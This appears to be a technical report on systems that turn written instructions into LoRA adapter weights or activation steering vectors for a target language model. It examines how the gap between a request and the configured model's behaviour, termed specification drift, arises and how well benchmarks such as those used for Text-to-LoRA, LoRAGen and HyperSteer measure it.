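# Specification drift when one model turns instructions into another model's weights or activations

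## What does it mean for one model to set another model's weights or activations?

Most people who want a language model to behave differently put a written instruction in front of their question. In recent years, researchers have also built systems in which one network, the interpreter, turns a written request into extra weights for a second network, the target model, or into changes to its internal state. The request describes how the target model should behave or what it should take as true. The target model's original weights stay frozen, and it may never receive the request as text. The target model with the interpreter's output applied is called the configured model.

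Suppose a developer wants a model to follow the instruction "answer only in valid JSON", a strict text format that programs use to exchange data. The developer can put the instruction in the prompt, where anyone can read it and the target model processes it along with every question. Alternatively, a second model, the interpreter, can convert the instruction into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer loads into the target model before removing the instruction from the prompt. The interpreter can also output a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to the target model's internal state while it runs. If the chosen method works as intended, a user cannot tell which one it was, because a question about the capital of France returns only a small JSON object in each case. This example is hypothetical, but methods for turning instructions into adapters and steering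 vectors exist.

### Weights, activations and the two kinds of update

Training sets a model's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while turning a particular input into an output. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector of activations called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the stream is a convenient place to intervene from outside.

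An adapter changes the weights. The kind that matters most here is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, a small whole number; B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant that scales the update. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count for an adapter as r(n_in + n_out), with sizes like these as its example. At rank 8, that is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original matrix.

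This saving limits the update, since at rank 8 it can shift the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task seldom needs more, and on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. With rank 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can add BA to the weights for one job, then subtract it and add a different one for the next.

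Normally somebody fits A and B by gradient descent on examples of the task. B starts at zero, so the adapter does nothing at first and acquires its effect from the examples. The result is a directly trained adapter, and it serves as the yardstick for a generated one. An interpreter skips the fitting. It is a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the parameters of another neural network, and *Parametric Skills* (2026) writes it as a plain function of a text s:

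Φ(s) = h_θ(g(s))

A frozen text encoder g turns the description into a vector. The hypernetwork h, with its own trained weights θ, turns that vector into an A and a B for each layer it adapts. This takes a single forward pass, which is one run through the network with no training. The hypernetwork sets the size of the update as well as its direction. In *Code2LoRA* (2026), for instance, learned scale factors control the magnitude of the generated matrices. So for the JSON request, the interpreter has to determine both what to change and by how much from only five words.

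Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations:

h′ = h + Δ

where h is the residual stream at some layer and Δ is the steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed Δ from a pair of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each, recorded the activations at one layer, took the difference, and multiplied it by a strength coefficient c. Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, brought the model round to weddings more than 90 percent of the time at the best layer, against roughly 2 percent without it. People chose the prompts there, and tuning picked the layer and the strength. A text-conditioned steerer such as HyperSteer puts a trained network in place of the prompt pair, so that Δ becomes a function of the request.

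Steering of this kind depends on the empirical finding that models represent some traits as linear directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the traits for which researchers have found such directions. One would have to check whether a given model has one for "only valid JSON".

The two kinds of update also differ in whether they depend on the input. An adapter adds (α/r)BAx to a layer's output, which varies with the input x, while a steering vector in its simplest form adds the same Δ whatever the model is processing. A constant Δ cannot specify where the braces, quotation marks and commas go in valid JSON, for example. It can probably only bring out a skill the target model already has, whereas an adapter has at least some room to add one.

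### From layer vectors to agent skills

The idea is older than today's language models. Ha, Dai and Le (2016) named the hypernetwork in *HyperNetworks* and credited a forerunner, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "fast weights" of 1992, in which one network produces weight changes for another. Their main result concerned hypernetworks that adjust a recurrent network's weights at every step, based on the text or other sequence it is processing. A simpler kind used only a short learned vector for each layer, partly to reduce the number of parameters. In a test on handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters expanded a vector of four numbers into 12,544 weights. The classifier that used them reached 99.24 percent accuracy, compared with 99.28 percent for the conventional method. A tiny input can evidently be enough to produce good weights, but training had tuned these four numbers to that one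 task, so the hypernetwork did not have to interpret them. Researchers have since given hypernetworks many other inputs, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists task descriptions, class identities and random noise among them.

By 2020 researchers were also using written descriptions. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (Ye and Ren, 2021) cites a system from that year that adapted an image classifier's parameters to natural-language descriptions, and applies the approach to pretrained language models. Its hypernetwork generated adapters, of a design older than LoRA, from questions such as whether a national park allows mountain bikes. The target model then had to answer the question for one park after another. On tasks new to the system, the share that the larger of the two target models solved to a high standard rose slightly, from 3.98 to 4.43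 percent. The target model still had the description in its input, so the adapter only had to supplement it.

Replacing the instruction in a model's input has proved hard. *HyperTuning* (Phang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) trained a hypernetwork to output LoRA weights, or prefixes (extra vectors for the attention layers), from worked examples, task definitions or both. On one benchmark of unseen tasks, with worked examples as the hypernetwork's input, the resulting models averaged 53.3 with LoRA and 54.6 with prefixes, compared with 55.4 for a fully fine-tuned model that had the examples in its prompt. But Ivison, Bhagia and colleagues noted in *HINT* (2022) that HyperTuning performed far below the baselines when the target model's input did not include the instruction. Their own system, which turned instructions into adapters and prefixes, had much the same problem. They closed the gap by also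 passing an encoded copy of the instruction directly to the part of the target model that writes the answer.

The lower task score is only an early sign that part of an instruction may be lost when the hypernetwork converts it into weights. The score doesn't show whether the hypernetwork misread the instruction or produced an update too weak to carry it out.

*Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (Xiao, Held and colleagues, 2023) used a hypernetwork to generate LoRA adapters for English dialects. Its input was a vector of grammatical features that linguists had already coded for each dialect. In detecting duplicate questions, the generated adapters did about as well as a rival method given some 250 examples of the dialect, though for Colloquial Singaporean English they only matched the rival method given about 25. Because the linguists had done the interpreting beforehand,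 the network had no written instructions to misinterpret.

In 2025 and 2026 the range of inputs grew. Text-to-LoRA generates adapters from task descriptions, and Doc-to-LoRA generates them from documents. *Code2LoRA* starts from a whole code repository and summarises its millions of tokens in a single vector. *Parametric Skills* and *LatentSkill* (2026) start from skills, the written instructions that AI agents use to carry out a kind of job. In *vSFT* (2026), an agent uses a hypernetwork to revise its own weights while it works, in response to natural-language feedback from a supervisor. Training has also grown. In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained their hypernetwork on 6 billion tokens, which they say is far more than any earlier effort used. They also say that recent research has converged on generating LoRA adapters.

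### Why people build them

The main attraction of having one model set another's weights is speed. Fine-tuning requires collecting examples, running a training job and adjusting its settings for each new task. *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA*, from Sakana AI, the company behind both systems, calls the alternative cost amortization: the developer trains the hypernetwork once, and each new adapter then takes less than a second.

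Prompts need no training, but a long one takes up room in the model's context window and adds computation to every answer. Ivison and colleagues compare the compute needed to repeat an instruction with the compute needed to convert it once. Let N be the compute needed to process one token, t the length of the instruction, i the length of each input and n the number of inputs. Repeating the instruction every time takes Nn(t + i), while converting it once takes about N(t + ni). With a 500-token instruction and a hundred inputs of 100 tokens each, repetition takes 60,000N and conversion takes 10,500N, a nearly sixfold difference. In their experiments, conversion reduced compute by up to a factor of four at similar performance. Many current systems can store the processed instruction and reuse it, which narrows the advantage. Converting a five-word request about JSON would save almost no compute.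 Conversion is most useful for long documents, large skill libraries and instructions that apply to thousands of inputs.

*vSFT* also points out that people can keep and edit their adapters as text, and generate the weights only when they need them.

### Specification drift

Specification drift is the gap between the behaviour a request calls for and what the configured model does. With the JSON request, the interpreter might make a reading error and produce an update that makes the target model talk about JSON instead of answering in it. The update might also have the right direction but be too weak, a strength error that leaves the JSON wrapped in a friendly sentence, so a program cannot parse the output. Or the update could have a side effect, such as making the answers curt or less accurate even though the format is perfect.

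"Specification drift" has no settled meaning in AI alignment research, but software engineers use "spec drift" for a related problem. *Spec-driven development*, an account by the consultancy Thoughtworks of writing software from specifications with AI help, calls it inherently hard to avoid. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes the typical case, in which developers change the code, put off updating the written specification, and see no warning because the tests still pass. Participants in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) also reported a second pattern, in which a coding agent departs from the specification while implementing it. This pattern is closer to the drift discussed in this report, because the specification stays the same and the thing built from it is wrong. Brennan and Cheong's *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) is closer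 still, using "behavioral drift" for departures from an agent's specified profile. However, its agents get the specification as a natural-language description, and no second network turns it into weights.

"Drift" is a slightly misleading word for errors in a generated adapter because it suggests slow movement. The full error can be present as soon as the interpreter has run, and the adapter then stays the same until somebody generates another.

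Unlike a model that rewrites prompts, these systems output their interpretation of a request as numbers. Suppose a model rewrote the user's request as a longer prompt and turned "answer only in valid JSON" into "answer questions about JSON". A reviewer could read the mistake in English and delete it. An interpreter that made the same mistake would output 65,536 numbers to adapt one matrix at rank 8, or about 4.2 million for a 32-layer model with two such matrices adapted in each layer, and nobody can proofread those. Editing the adapter "as text" does not help much either, because that means editing the request, which was already correct.

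A prompt offers some transparency because its words stay in the target model's input each time it answers and no other network has interpreted them first, although the target model's own reading of them also consists of activations. A directly trained adapter is a harder comparison, because its weights are just as opaque as generated ones, but a reviewer can at least go through the training examples and see what they teach. The steering vectors of Turner and colleagues come with a readable pair of prompts. An interpreter that goes straight from a sentence to an adapter leaves no such intermediate record, so a reviewer has to find errors in the adapter's weights or in what the configured model does.

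## How does a text-to-adapter generator learn what a description means?

Nobody can write down which weights correspond to "valid JSON", so an interpreter has to learn the link between words and weights in training. What it learns depends on the training loss, which can fall a long way even if the interpreter makes little use of the request. This effect is easiest to study in Text-to-LoRA, the Sakana AI system that generates adapters from task descriptions. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Text-to-LoRA*, and it is the point of comparison for several later systems.

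### From a description to two matrices

The description first goes through gte-large-en-v1.5, an off-the-shelf embedding model, which turns a text into a vector of fixed length. Models of this type give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. This encoder stays frozen. The system then attaches two more vectors, which it does learn. One identifies a layer of the target model, and the other identifies the module, meaning which matrix in that layer to adapt. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers, takes the three vectors together and outputs A and B for that one matrix:

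(A, B) at module m, layer ℓ = h_θ(g(s), e_m, e_ℓ)

This is the general hypernetwork formula, h_θ(g(s)), with the MLP as h_θ and the module and layer vectors e_m and e_ℓ as extra inputs. The same MLP handles every position in the target model and processes them all in one batch, so a single forward pass produces the whole adapter. The main target model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The adapter changes two matrices per layer, which gives 64 positions, and at rank 8 the MLP outputs about 3.4 million numbers in total.

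Most of the generator's parameters are in its last layer, which must be wide enough to output whole matrices. Charakorn and colleagues therefore built three sizes. The largest, with 55 million parameters, outputs the adapter's A and B matrices together. The medium one, with 34 million, shares one output layer between the two matrices, and the small one, with 5 million, produces them one rank at a time.

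The description is the only information about the new task that the generator gets. *PRISP* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, writes the system as a function H_ψ(t) of the description t alone. If the encoder gives two requests almost the same vector, the MLP will most likely output almost the same adapter for both. Liu and colleagues, who built the rival system SHINE, call the reuse of one MLP with such a small input a severe bottleneck. They add that it may be adequate for Text-to-LoRA, whose purpose they see as changing a model's style or bringing out abilities it already has, rather than teaching it new facts. *LatentSkill* also notes that the MLP does not explicitly model how the updates to different layers interact. Both points are based on the design, and neither paper measured how often Text-to-LoRA misreads a description.

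### What the two training losses measure

Charakorn and colleagues trained the generator in two ways. The first copies existing adapters. Each training task has a directly trained adapter, and the generator learns to reproduce it from the task's description:

L_copy = average over tasks i of ‖h_θ(s_i) − (A_i, B_i)‖

The target model does not run during this training, so the loss penalises equal errors in two weights equally, even if one weight hardly affects behaviour and the other affects it a great deal. The generator is also trained to copy any quirks that an adapter picked up from its own training examples.

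*LoRAGen* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem. Only the product BA affects the target model, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A does not change the model's behaviour, but it produces a large error under L_copy. More generally, for any invertible matrix R, the pair BR and R⁻¹A gives the same update as B and A.

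Huang and colleagues tested whether tasks with similar descriptions also had similar adapters, using a library of 112 adapters for FLAN-T5-large, an older Google model. Adapter similarity rose with description similarity when they compared the products BA, but the correlation was close to zero when they compared the A and B matrices directly. A generator that copies A and B from this library therefore has targets whose similarities are almost unrelated to what the descriptions mean. The finding concerns only rank order, because the similarities between full adapters were often near zero.

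The second method trains on task answers. The system picks a task, one of its descriptions and one example with input x and correct output y. It generates an adapter from the description, applies it to the target model, and measures how far the model's answer to x is from y. The error signal then passes back through the frozen target model and updates only the generator:

L_answers = average of loss( f_{W+ΔW(s)}(x), y )

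*Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective for a smaller generator. Ye and Ren had trained their hypernetwork on answers in 2021, after first fine-tuning the target model itself on all the tasks with the descriptions in its input.

L_answers avoids the problem of equivalent matrices because it depends only on behaviour, but it doesn't directly reward the generator for using the description. If one fixed adapter improved the target model on every training task, a generator that produced it for every description would already have a much lower loss than using no adapter. Using the description lowers the loss further only where the right answer depends on something that can't be inferred from the input. The task is fairly obvious from an arithmetic word problem, but not from a product review, where it might be to identify the reviewer's opinion or to write a title.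 The generator should therefore learn to use descriptions mainly from training tasks that have the same kind of input but require different outputs.

Each loss also leaves behaviour outside its training material unconstrained. If no training task depended on a strict output format, neither method would train the generator to connect the word "JSON" with braces and quotation marks.

Training the generator on answers worked better on unseen tasks than training it to copy existing adapters, with average scores of 66.3 and 61.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*. Charakorn and colleagues attribute the difference to the way training on answers groups similar tasks together. Copying does work for storage. A generator trained to copy nine adapters matched the originals on their own test sets, and the method can compress hundreds, although Sakana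 AI calls that compression lossy in its announcement of the system, *Text-to-LoRA*. But to retrieve a stored adapter, a description only has to identify one item in a library, so an arbitrary label would work as well.

The training data also had many more wordings than tasks. It came from Super-Natural Instructions, a large public collection of language tasks. After 11 tasks were set aside for evaluation and 10 were removed because they overlapped with the test benchmarks, 479 remained. Abdalla and colleagues, who reused the descriptions, count 128 for each task, or 61,312 in all. So many wordings should teach the generator to ignore differences in phrasing, but it has only 479 tasks from which to learn which differences in meaning call for a different adapter. The descriptions can also be vague. One for mathematical word problems begins, "This task challenges your problem-solving abilities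 through mathematical reasoning", and goes on to ask for careful, systematic work. It names a subject and a general attitude, and is much less precise than a rule such as "answer only in valid JSON".

### How much of the gain depends on the description

*LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives the main results on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The ten benchmarks cover reasoning, mathematics and programming. The comparison with directly trained adapters leaves out two of them, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (a programming test). The multi-task adapter is a single LoRA adapter fitted to all 479 training tasks, and it does not change with the description.

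| Mistral-7B-Instruct with | Ten benchmarks (%) | Eight benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no adapter | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| Description in the prompt, no adapter | 60.6 | – |
| One multi-task adapter | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA adapter | 67.7 | 73.9 |
| Directly trained adapters | – | 75.8 |

On the eight benchmarks, direct training raised the average by 15.8 points, from 60.0 to 75.8. The generated adapters raised it by 13.9 points, or 88 percent of that gain, without any examples from the new tasks. The multi-task adapter, which receives no description, raised it by 11.9 points, or 75 percent, so the generated adapters were only 2.0 points ahead. On all ten benchmarks the difference is 1.4 points, out of a total gain of 11.9 over the plain prompt.

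A good average is therefore weak evidence that the generator learned what the descriptions mean. The Decoder reports that Text-to-LoRA reaches about 98 percent of the performance of directly trained adapters. This comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the multi-task adapter reaches 95 percent by the same measure and the model with no adapter reaches 79 percent.

Much of the improvement that does not depend on a description probably comes from answering in the format the benchmarks expect. With a plain prompt, Mistral scored 45.0 percent on Winogrande, a test in which the model chooses between two words to fill a gap and guessing would score about 50 percent. The below-chance score is more likely due to Mistral failing to state its choice in an acceptable form than to bad reasoning, and training on almost any set of short-answer tasks could correct that.

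The 2.0-point difference may understate or overstate how much reading the description helps. It is too low if Text-to-LoRA uses the description for some of the 11.9 points that the multi-task adapter gains without one. But the generator also has 55 million trainable parameters, against the multi-task adapter's 3.4 million, and the extra capacity could account for part of its lead. Directly trained adapters are not a strict upper limit on Text-to-LoRA's performance either. When Abdalla and colleagues reran the comparison, Text-to-LoRA scored higher than those adapters on Winogrande (59.8 to 57.0) and on MBPP, a programming test (52.4 to 47.9).

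That second run, on the same 479 training tasks, also produced a smaller lead. Text-to-LoRA averaged 66.4 percent over the ten benchmarks and the multi-task adapter 65.4. A rank-based statistical test found no significant difference between them, but with only ten benchmarks it had little power to detect one. Most of Text-to-LoRA's lead came from MBPP, where it was ahead by 3.3 points, and HumanEval, where it was ahead by 2.7. On the other eight benchmarks its average lead was only about 0.2 points, and the multi-task adapter was ahead on three of them.

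The gap between direct training and the multi-task adapter was largest on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Direct training scored 87.9 percent, the multi-task adapter 63.4 and Text-to-LoRA 64.9. Direct training therefore improved on the multi-task adapter by 24.5 points, while Text-to-LoRA, using the task description, improved on it by 1.5. Across the eight benchmarks in the original comparison, the multi-task adapter scored 4.8 points below direct training in the second run, and Text-to-LoRA closed about 0.8 points of that gap. In the original results, it closed 2.0 points of a 3.9-point gap.

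Some of this shortfall may come from the descriptions. A sentence or two about a benchmark cannot convey everything that thousands of training examples do, so even a generator that interpreted the description perfectly would fall short of direct training. Adding the description to the unadapted model's prompt raised its average score over ten benchmarks by only 4.8 points, and lowered its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 71.6 to 67.6. With three worked examples in the prompt instead, the model averaged 61.0 percent, about the same as with the description.

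Abdalla and colleagues' own generator, Zhyper, makes the division between shared and description-dependent weights explicit. It learns one A and one B for each position and uses them for every task. The hypernetwork outputs only a short vector z, which scales the update along each of its r directions:

ΔW = B diag(z) A

If z never changed, this would be an ordinary multi-task adapter. At rank 8, the description controls eight numbers per matrix, or 512 across all 64 positions in Mistral, while Text-to-LoRA generates millions. Zhyper still averaged 65.9 percent, half a point below Text-to-LoRA in the same run. So a model can do nearly as well on these benchmarks when almost the entire adapter is the same for every request.

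Hyperdecoders generates a new adapter for each input sequence instead of using a task description. In Charakorn and colleagues' tests, it averaged 67.3 percent, almost the same as Text-to-LoRA's 67.7. On these benchmarks, the input seems to be about as useful as a task description for generating the right adapter.

### Changing the description and keeping the task

Giving the generator the wrong description tests more directly whether it uses the description. Charakorn and colleagues compared descriptions that fit the benchmark (aligned) with ones that did not (unaligned) at test time. Adapters generated from unaligned descriptions scored lower. The generator and the benchmark questions were the same in both cases, so the description must have made the difference. This is better evidence that the generator uses the description than any of the averages above.

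The Decoder describes a GSM8K question about counting sheep. The unadapted Mistral model answered it incorrectly, as did the model with an adapter generated from a generic description. With adapters generated from precise, task-specific descriptions, the model reached the correct answer, though through different calculations. This is only one example, but it fits the broader finding that vague descriptions reduce performance. Text-to-LoRA also remained sensitive to wording despite its 128 descriptions per task.

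However, even a generator trained on answers can produce reasonable adapters from random descriptions, according to SourcePulse's *text-to-lora*, a summary of the project's public code. This report is second-hand and gives no scores, so it deserves limited weight. But the result would be expected if the generator had learned a generally useful update that it produces for any description, plus a smaller adjustment that depends on the text. A wrong description would then spoil the adjustment but leave most of the general benefit.

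The aligned and unaligned descriptions test for only a fairly coarse understanding of the text. A generator could do well by recognising only the subject of a description, such as arithmetic. "Solve the problem and show every step" and "solve the problem and give only the number" have the same subject, and an adapter that confused them would still get full marks on a benchmark that checks only the final number. Descriptions that share a subject but call for opposite behaviour would be a stricter test.

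Other results also suggest that the generator relies on a new task's resemblance to its training tasks. Charakorn and colleagues found that performance on unseen tasks improved as they added training tasks, and The Decoder reports that performance depended on how closely a new task matched the training tasks. When the researchers plotted the generator's activations, the activations for different tasks formed distinct groups, which they read as a sign that it tailors adapters to specific tasks. The grouping shows that the generator distinguishes kinds of task, but a request to do the opposite of a familiar task could still fall in that task's group.

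### Generating adapters by diffusion

Huang and colleagues designed LoRAGen to correct the fault they had found in copying A and B. It still learns from a library of existing adapters, but it compares the full updates ΔW = BA. It uses two losses. The direction loss is

L_dir = 1 − ⟨ΔŴ, ΔW⟩ / (‖ΔŴ‖ ‖ΔW‖)

where ΔŴ is the generated update and ΔW the one from the library. It is zero when the two point the same way, whatever their size. The spectral loss compares their largest singular values, which measure how strongly an update acts along its main directions. Between them the losses cover what an update changes and by how much. They still measure distance from an existing adapter, and the target model's answers play no part in the training.

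LoRAGen works in two stages. First, an encoder compresses each matrix in the library adapters into a code of 64 numbers, and a decoder learns to turn the codes back into adapters. The decoder chooses among several small networks according to the layer and the type of matrix, because Huang and colleagues had found that adapters differ systematically between parts of the model. Second, a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, learns to produce the codes. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over 500 steps, guided by the embedded description. The decoder then turns the finished codes into an adapter. Generating an adapter takes about 0.6 seconds for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google.

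Each run starts from fresh noise, so the same request can produce different adapters, which does not happen with Text-to-LoRA. Huang and colleagues generated three sets of weights for each task but reported only the average score, so their results do not show how much the three differed.

LoRAGen's gains depended on its direction loss in a test on seven tasks from FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. The full system raised FLAN-T5-large's average from 36.8 percent to 96.0 percent. When Huang and colleagues dropped the direction loss and kept the spectral loss, the average was 36.9 percent, so updates of the right strength but the wrong direction barely improved the model.

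LoRAGen's score of 96.0 is close to the 96.2 of directly trained adapters and well above Text-to-LoRA's 88.7 in the same test. But an adapter made by averaging the weights of existing adapters, without using any description, scored 95.8. It gained 59.0 points over the unadapted model, compared with LoRAGen's 59.2. This test is therefore even weaker evidence than the Mistral benchmarks on whether a generator understands descriptions.

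The results on Gemma are more informative. Direct training raised the average score over eight benchmarks by 5.7 points, from 68.8 to 74.5. LoRAGen gained 3.9 points and the averaged adapter only 1.2, so a single adapter for all tasks was clearly not enough, and LoRAGen must have used the descriptions to tell the tasks apart. But these tasks came from its training library, so the descriptions could again have served as labels for adapters it had already seen.

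To test LoRAGen on unseen tasks, Huang and colleagues trained it on 136 other FLAN tasks, each with 20 descriptions written by a language model. On six new tasks, the unadapted model averaged 34.7 percent, Text-to-LoRA 35.2 and LoRAGen 40.2. Text-to-LoRA's half-point gain understates what it can do, because the version tested here learned by copying adapters, which Charakorn and colleagues had already found to be the weaker of their two methods for new tasks. Given only a description of each new task, LoRAGen gained 5.5 points, about 9 percent of the gain from adapters trained directly on those tasks, which average 96.0. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that their encoding of the description may not fully capture how a new task differs from the old ones.

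## How does a text-conditioned steerer turn a request into a change of activations?

A text-conditioned steerer outputs far fewer numbers than a generator like Text-to-LoRA. It changes the target model's activations at a single layer, and in the simplest case it outputs one vector, which has 2,304 numbers for Gemma-2-2B. The best-known example is HyperSteer, which Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) introduced in *HYPERSTEER*.

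### From a request to one vector

HyperSteer takes two texts: the request s and the user's question x. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the request is "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and the question asks how to sort lists of numbers. The steerer turns them into a vector, which the software adds to the residual stream at layer 20, at every token:

h′ = h + Δ(s, x)

The interpreter is a language model that starts as a copy of the target model without its last few layers (keeping 22 of 26 for Gemma-2-2B), and training then changes its weights. The target model first processes the question, and the software records its activations at layer 20. The interpreter then processes the request, with a cross-attention module in each layer that lets the request's tokens draw information from the recorded activations. A small network converts the interpreter's last activation, at the last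 token of the request, into Δ. The target model answers the question with Δ added and never receives the request as text.

Training uses the same kind of loss as Text-to-LoRA's second method. For each request and question there is an example answer y, and the loss measures how unlikely the steered model finds it:

L = −Σ log p(y_i | x, earlier tokens of y; h + Δ(s, x))

Sun and colleagues also trained a steerer to copy vectors that had been fitted directly to each request. It scored 0.375 on unseen requests, against 0.340 for training on answers. The test covered only ten requests, so the two methods are roughly level. It did not show the clear advantage that training on answers had in Text-to-LoRA.

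The training set paired each of about 16,000 requests with 72 questions, giving about 1.15 million examples. That is far more requests than Text-to-LoRA had tasks, but each request had only one wording. Performance on unseen requests rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training requests grew by the same factor.

Sun and colleagues built three variants, which differ in the information the interpreter gets about the question. One gets only the request, another gets the request followed by the text of the question, and the third uses cross-attention as described above. The scores below run from 0 to 2. "Seen" requests appeared in training, but the test questions did not.

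| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, held-out | 9B, seen | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, request only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, request and question text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Directly trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

With cross-attention, HyperSteer did better on requests it had never seen than ReFT-r1 did with a vector trained for each request. It matched prompting on seen requests but did clearly worse on held-out ones. Prompting involves no training on either set, and its scores suggest that the held-out requests were, if anything, slightly easier. HyperSteer's drop from 0.742 on seen requests to 0.608 on held-out ones therefore probably means that it steers less well on requests it wasn't trained on.

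Access to the question's activations raised the held-out score on the 2B model from 0.373 to 0.608. A vector computed from the request alone has to suit every question, while the cross-attention variant produces a new vector for each question. This variant is harder to check, because reviewing its vector for one question doesn't cover the vectors it will produce for others.

### What the score measures

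The scores come from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) described in *AxBench*. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2: C for whether the requested concept appears, I for whether the answer relates to the user's instruction, and F for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any mark is 0, the score is 0.

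Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, tested a later steerer, FLAS, on the same benchmark and published some of its answers. In one case the request was "numerical references or identifiers", and the question was why people can see the stars in the countryside but not in the city. The steered model mentioned 181,000 artificial lights, $1,200 in environmental damage and 75 stars in rural areas. The judge gave it C = 1, I = 2 and F = 1, for a score of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.2. The unsteered and prompted models gave ordinary explanations without such numbers, and both received C = 0 and scored 0.

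The winning answer's figures look invented, but that doesn't lower any of the three marks. The judge is told to base I only on whether the answer is on the right topic, regardless of how informative it is, and to ignore logical coherence when marking C. A steerer can therefore get a high score while making the target model's answers less accurate.

The average also does not show how failures are distributed. The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets for three marks of 1, so HyperSteer's held-out average of 0.608 on the 2B model means that at least 39 percent of its answers scored 0. For prompting, which averaged 0.762, the minimum is 24 percent. The combined score does not distinguish between the possible causes of a 0. The concept may be missing, which could be due to a reading error or an update that is too weak. The model may also have ignored the question or written gibberish,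 which are more typical of an update that is too strong.

AxBench tries 14 strengths for a steering vector, chooses the best one for each concept on half of the test questions, and reports results on the other half. This selection keeps some strength errors out of the score. Someone who types a new request into a steerer has no such test set for choosing the strength.

The judge makes mistakes too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that it gave a concept mark of 0 to several answers that matched the requested concept fully or closely.

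Despite these faults, AxBench is a better test of whether an interpreter uses the request than the Text-to-LoRA benchmarks, where a fixed adapter that received no description achieved most of the gain. On AxBench, a steerer can hardly make a model mention the right concept without information about which concept was requested. When Jin and colleagues removed the module through which the request enters FLAS, its score fell from 1.015 to 0.109.

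### Where the steerer's concepts come from

The 16,000 requests began as labels for the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few of them at a time. The features come without names, so a language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a short description of what the texts have in common. Wu and colleagues took the labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, where GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini had written most of them.

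These labels are often unreliable descriptions of features. *DECODE* (2026) notes that automatic explainers are prone to giving unfaithful explanations, and that a feature can seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions that tests of one feature at a time miss. Even a label that accurately describes when a feature is active may not predict what the feature does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects, or steer the model against the intended direction.

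Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the relabelled features came close to AxBench's result for directly trained LoRA adapters, far above the original result for sparse autoencoders. Better labels explain only part of the improvement, because the features their method selected also steered better than random ones under the old labels.

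A wrong feature label doesn't necessarily teach HyperSteer the wrong behavior, because training keeps the label's text and discards the feature. GPT-4o-mini writes example answers to fit that text, so if a feature that responds to dates is labeled "legal terminology", HyperSteer still learns from answers containing legal terms. Jin and colleagues even trained FLAS for Qwen3-4B, a model from another company, with labels derived from Gemma's features, and FLAS scored 0.960 on held-out requests.

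The steerer does inherit any fault in the label as a request. If the label is vague or combines two ideas, GPT-4o-mini has to choose an interpretation when it writes the answers, and the steerer learns that interpretation as the label's meaning. The judge scores answers against the same label, so an answer that faithfully follows a bad definition can get full marks. The held-out requests do not expose the problem because they come from the same list. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the labels limit the quality of their concepts.

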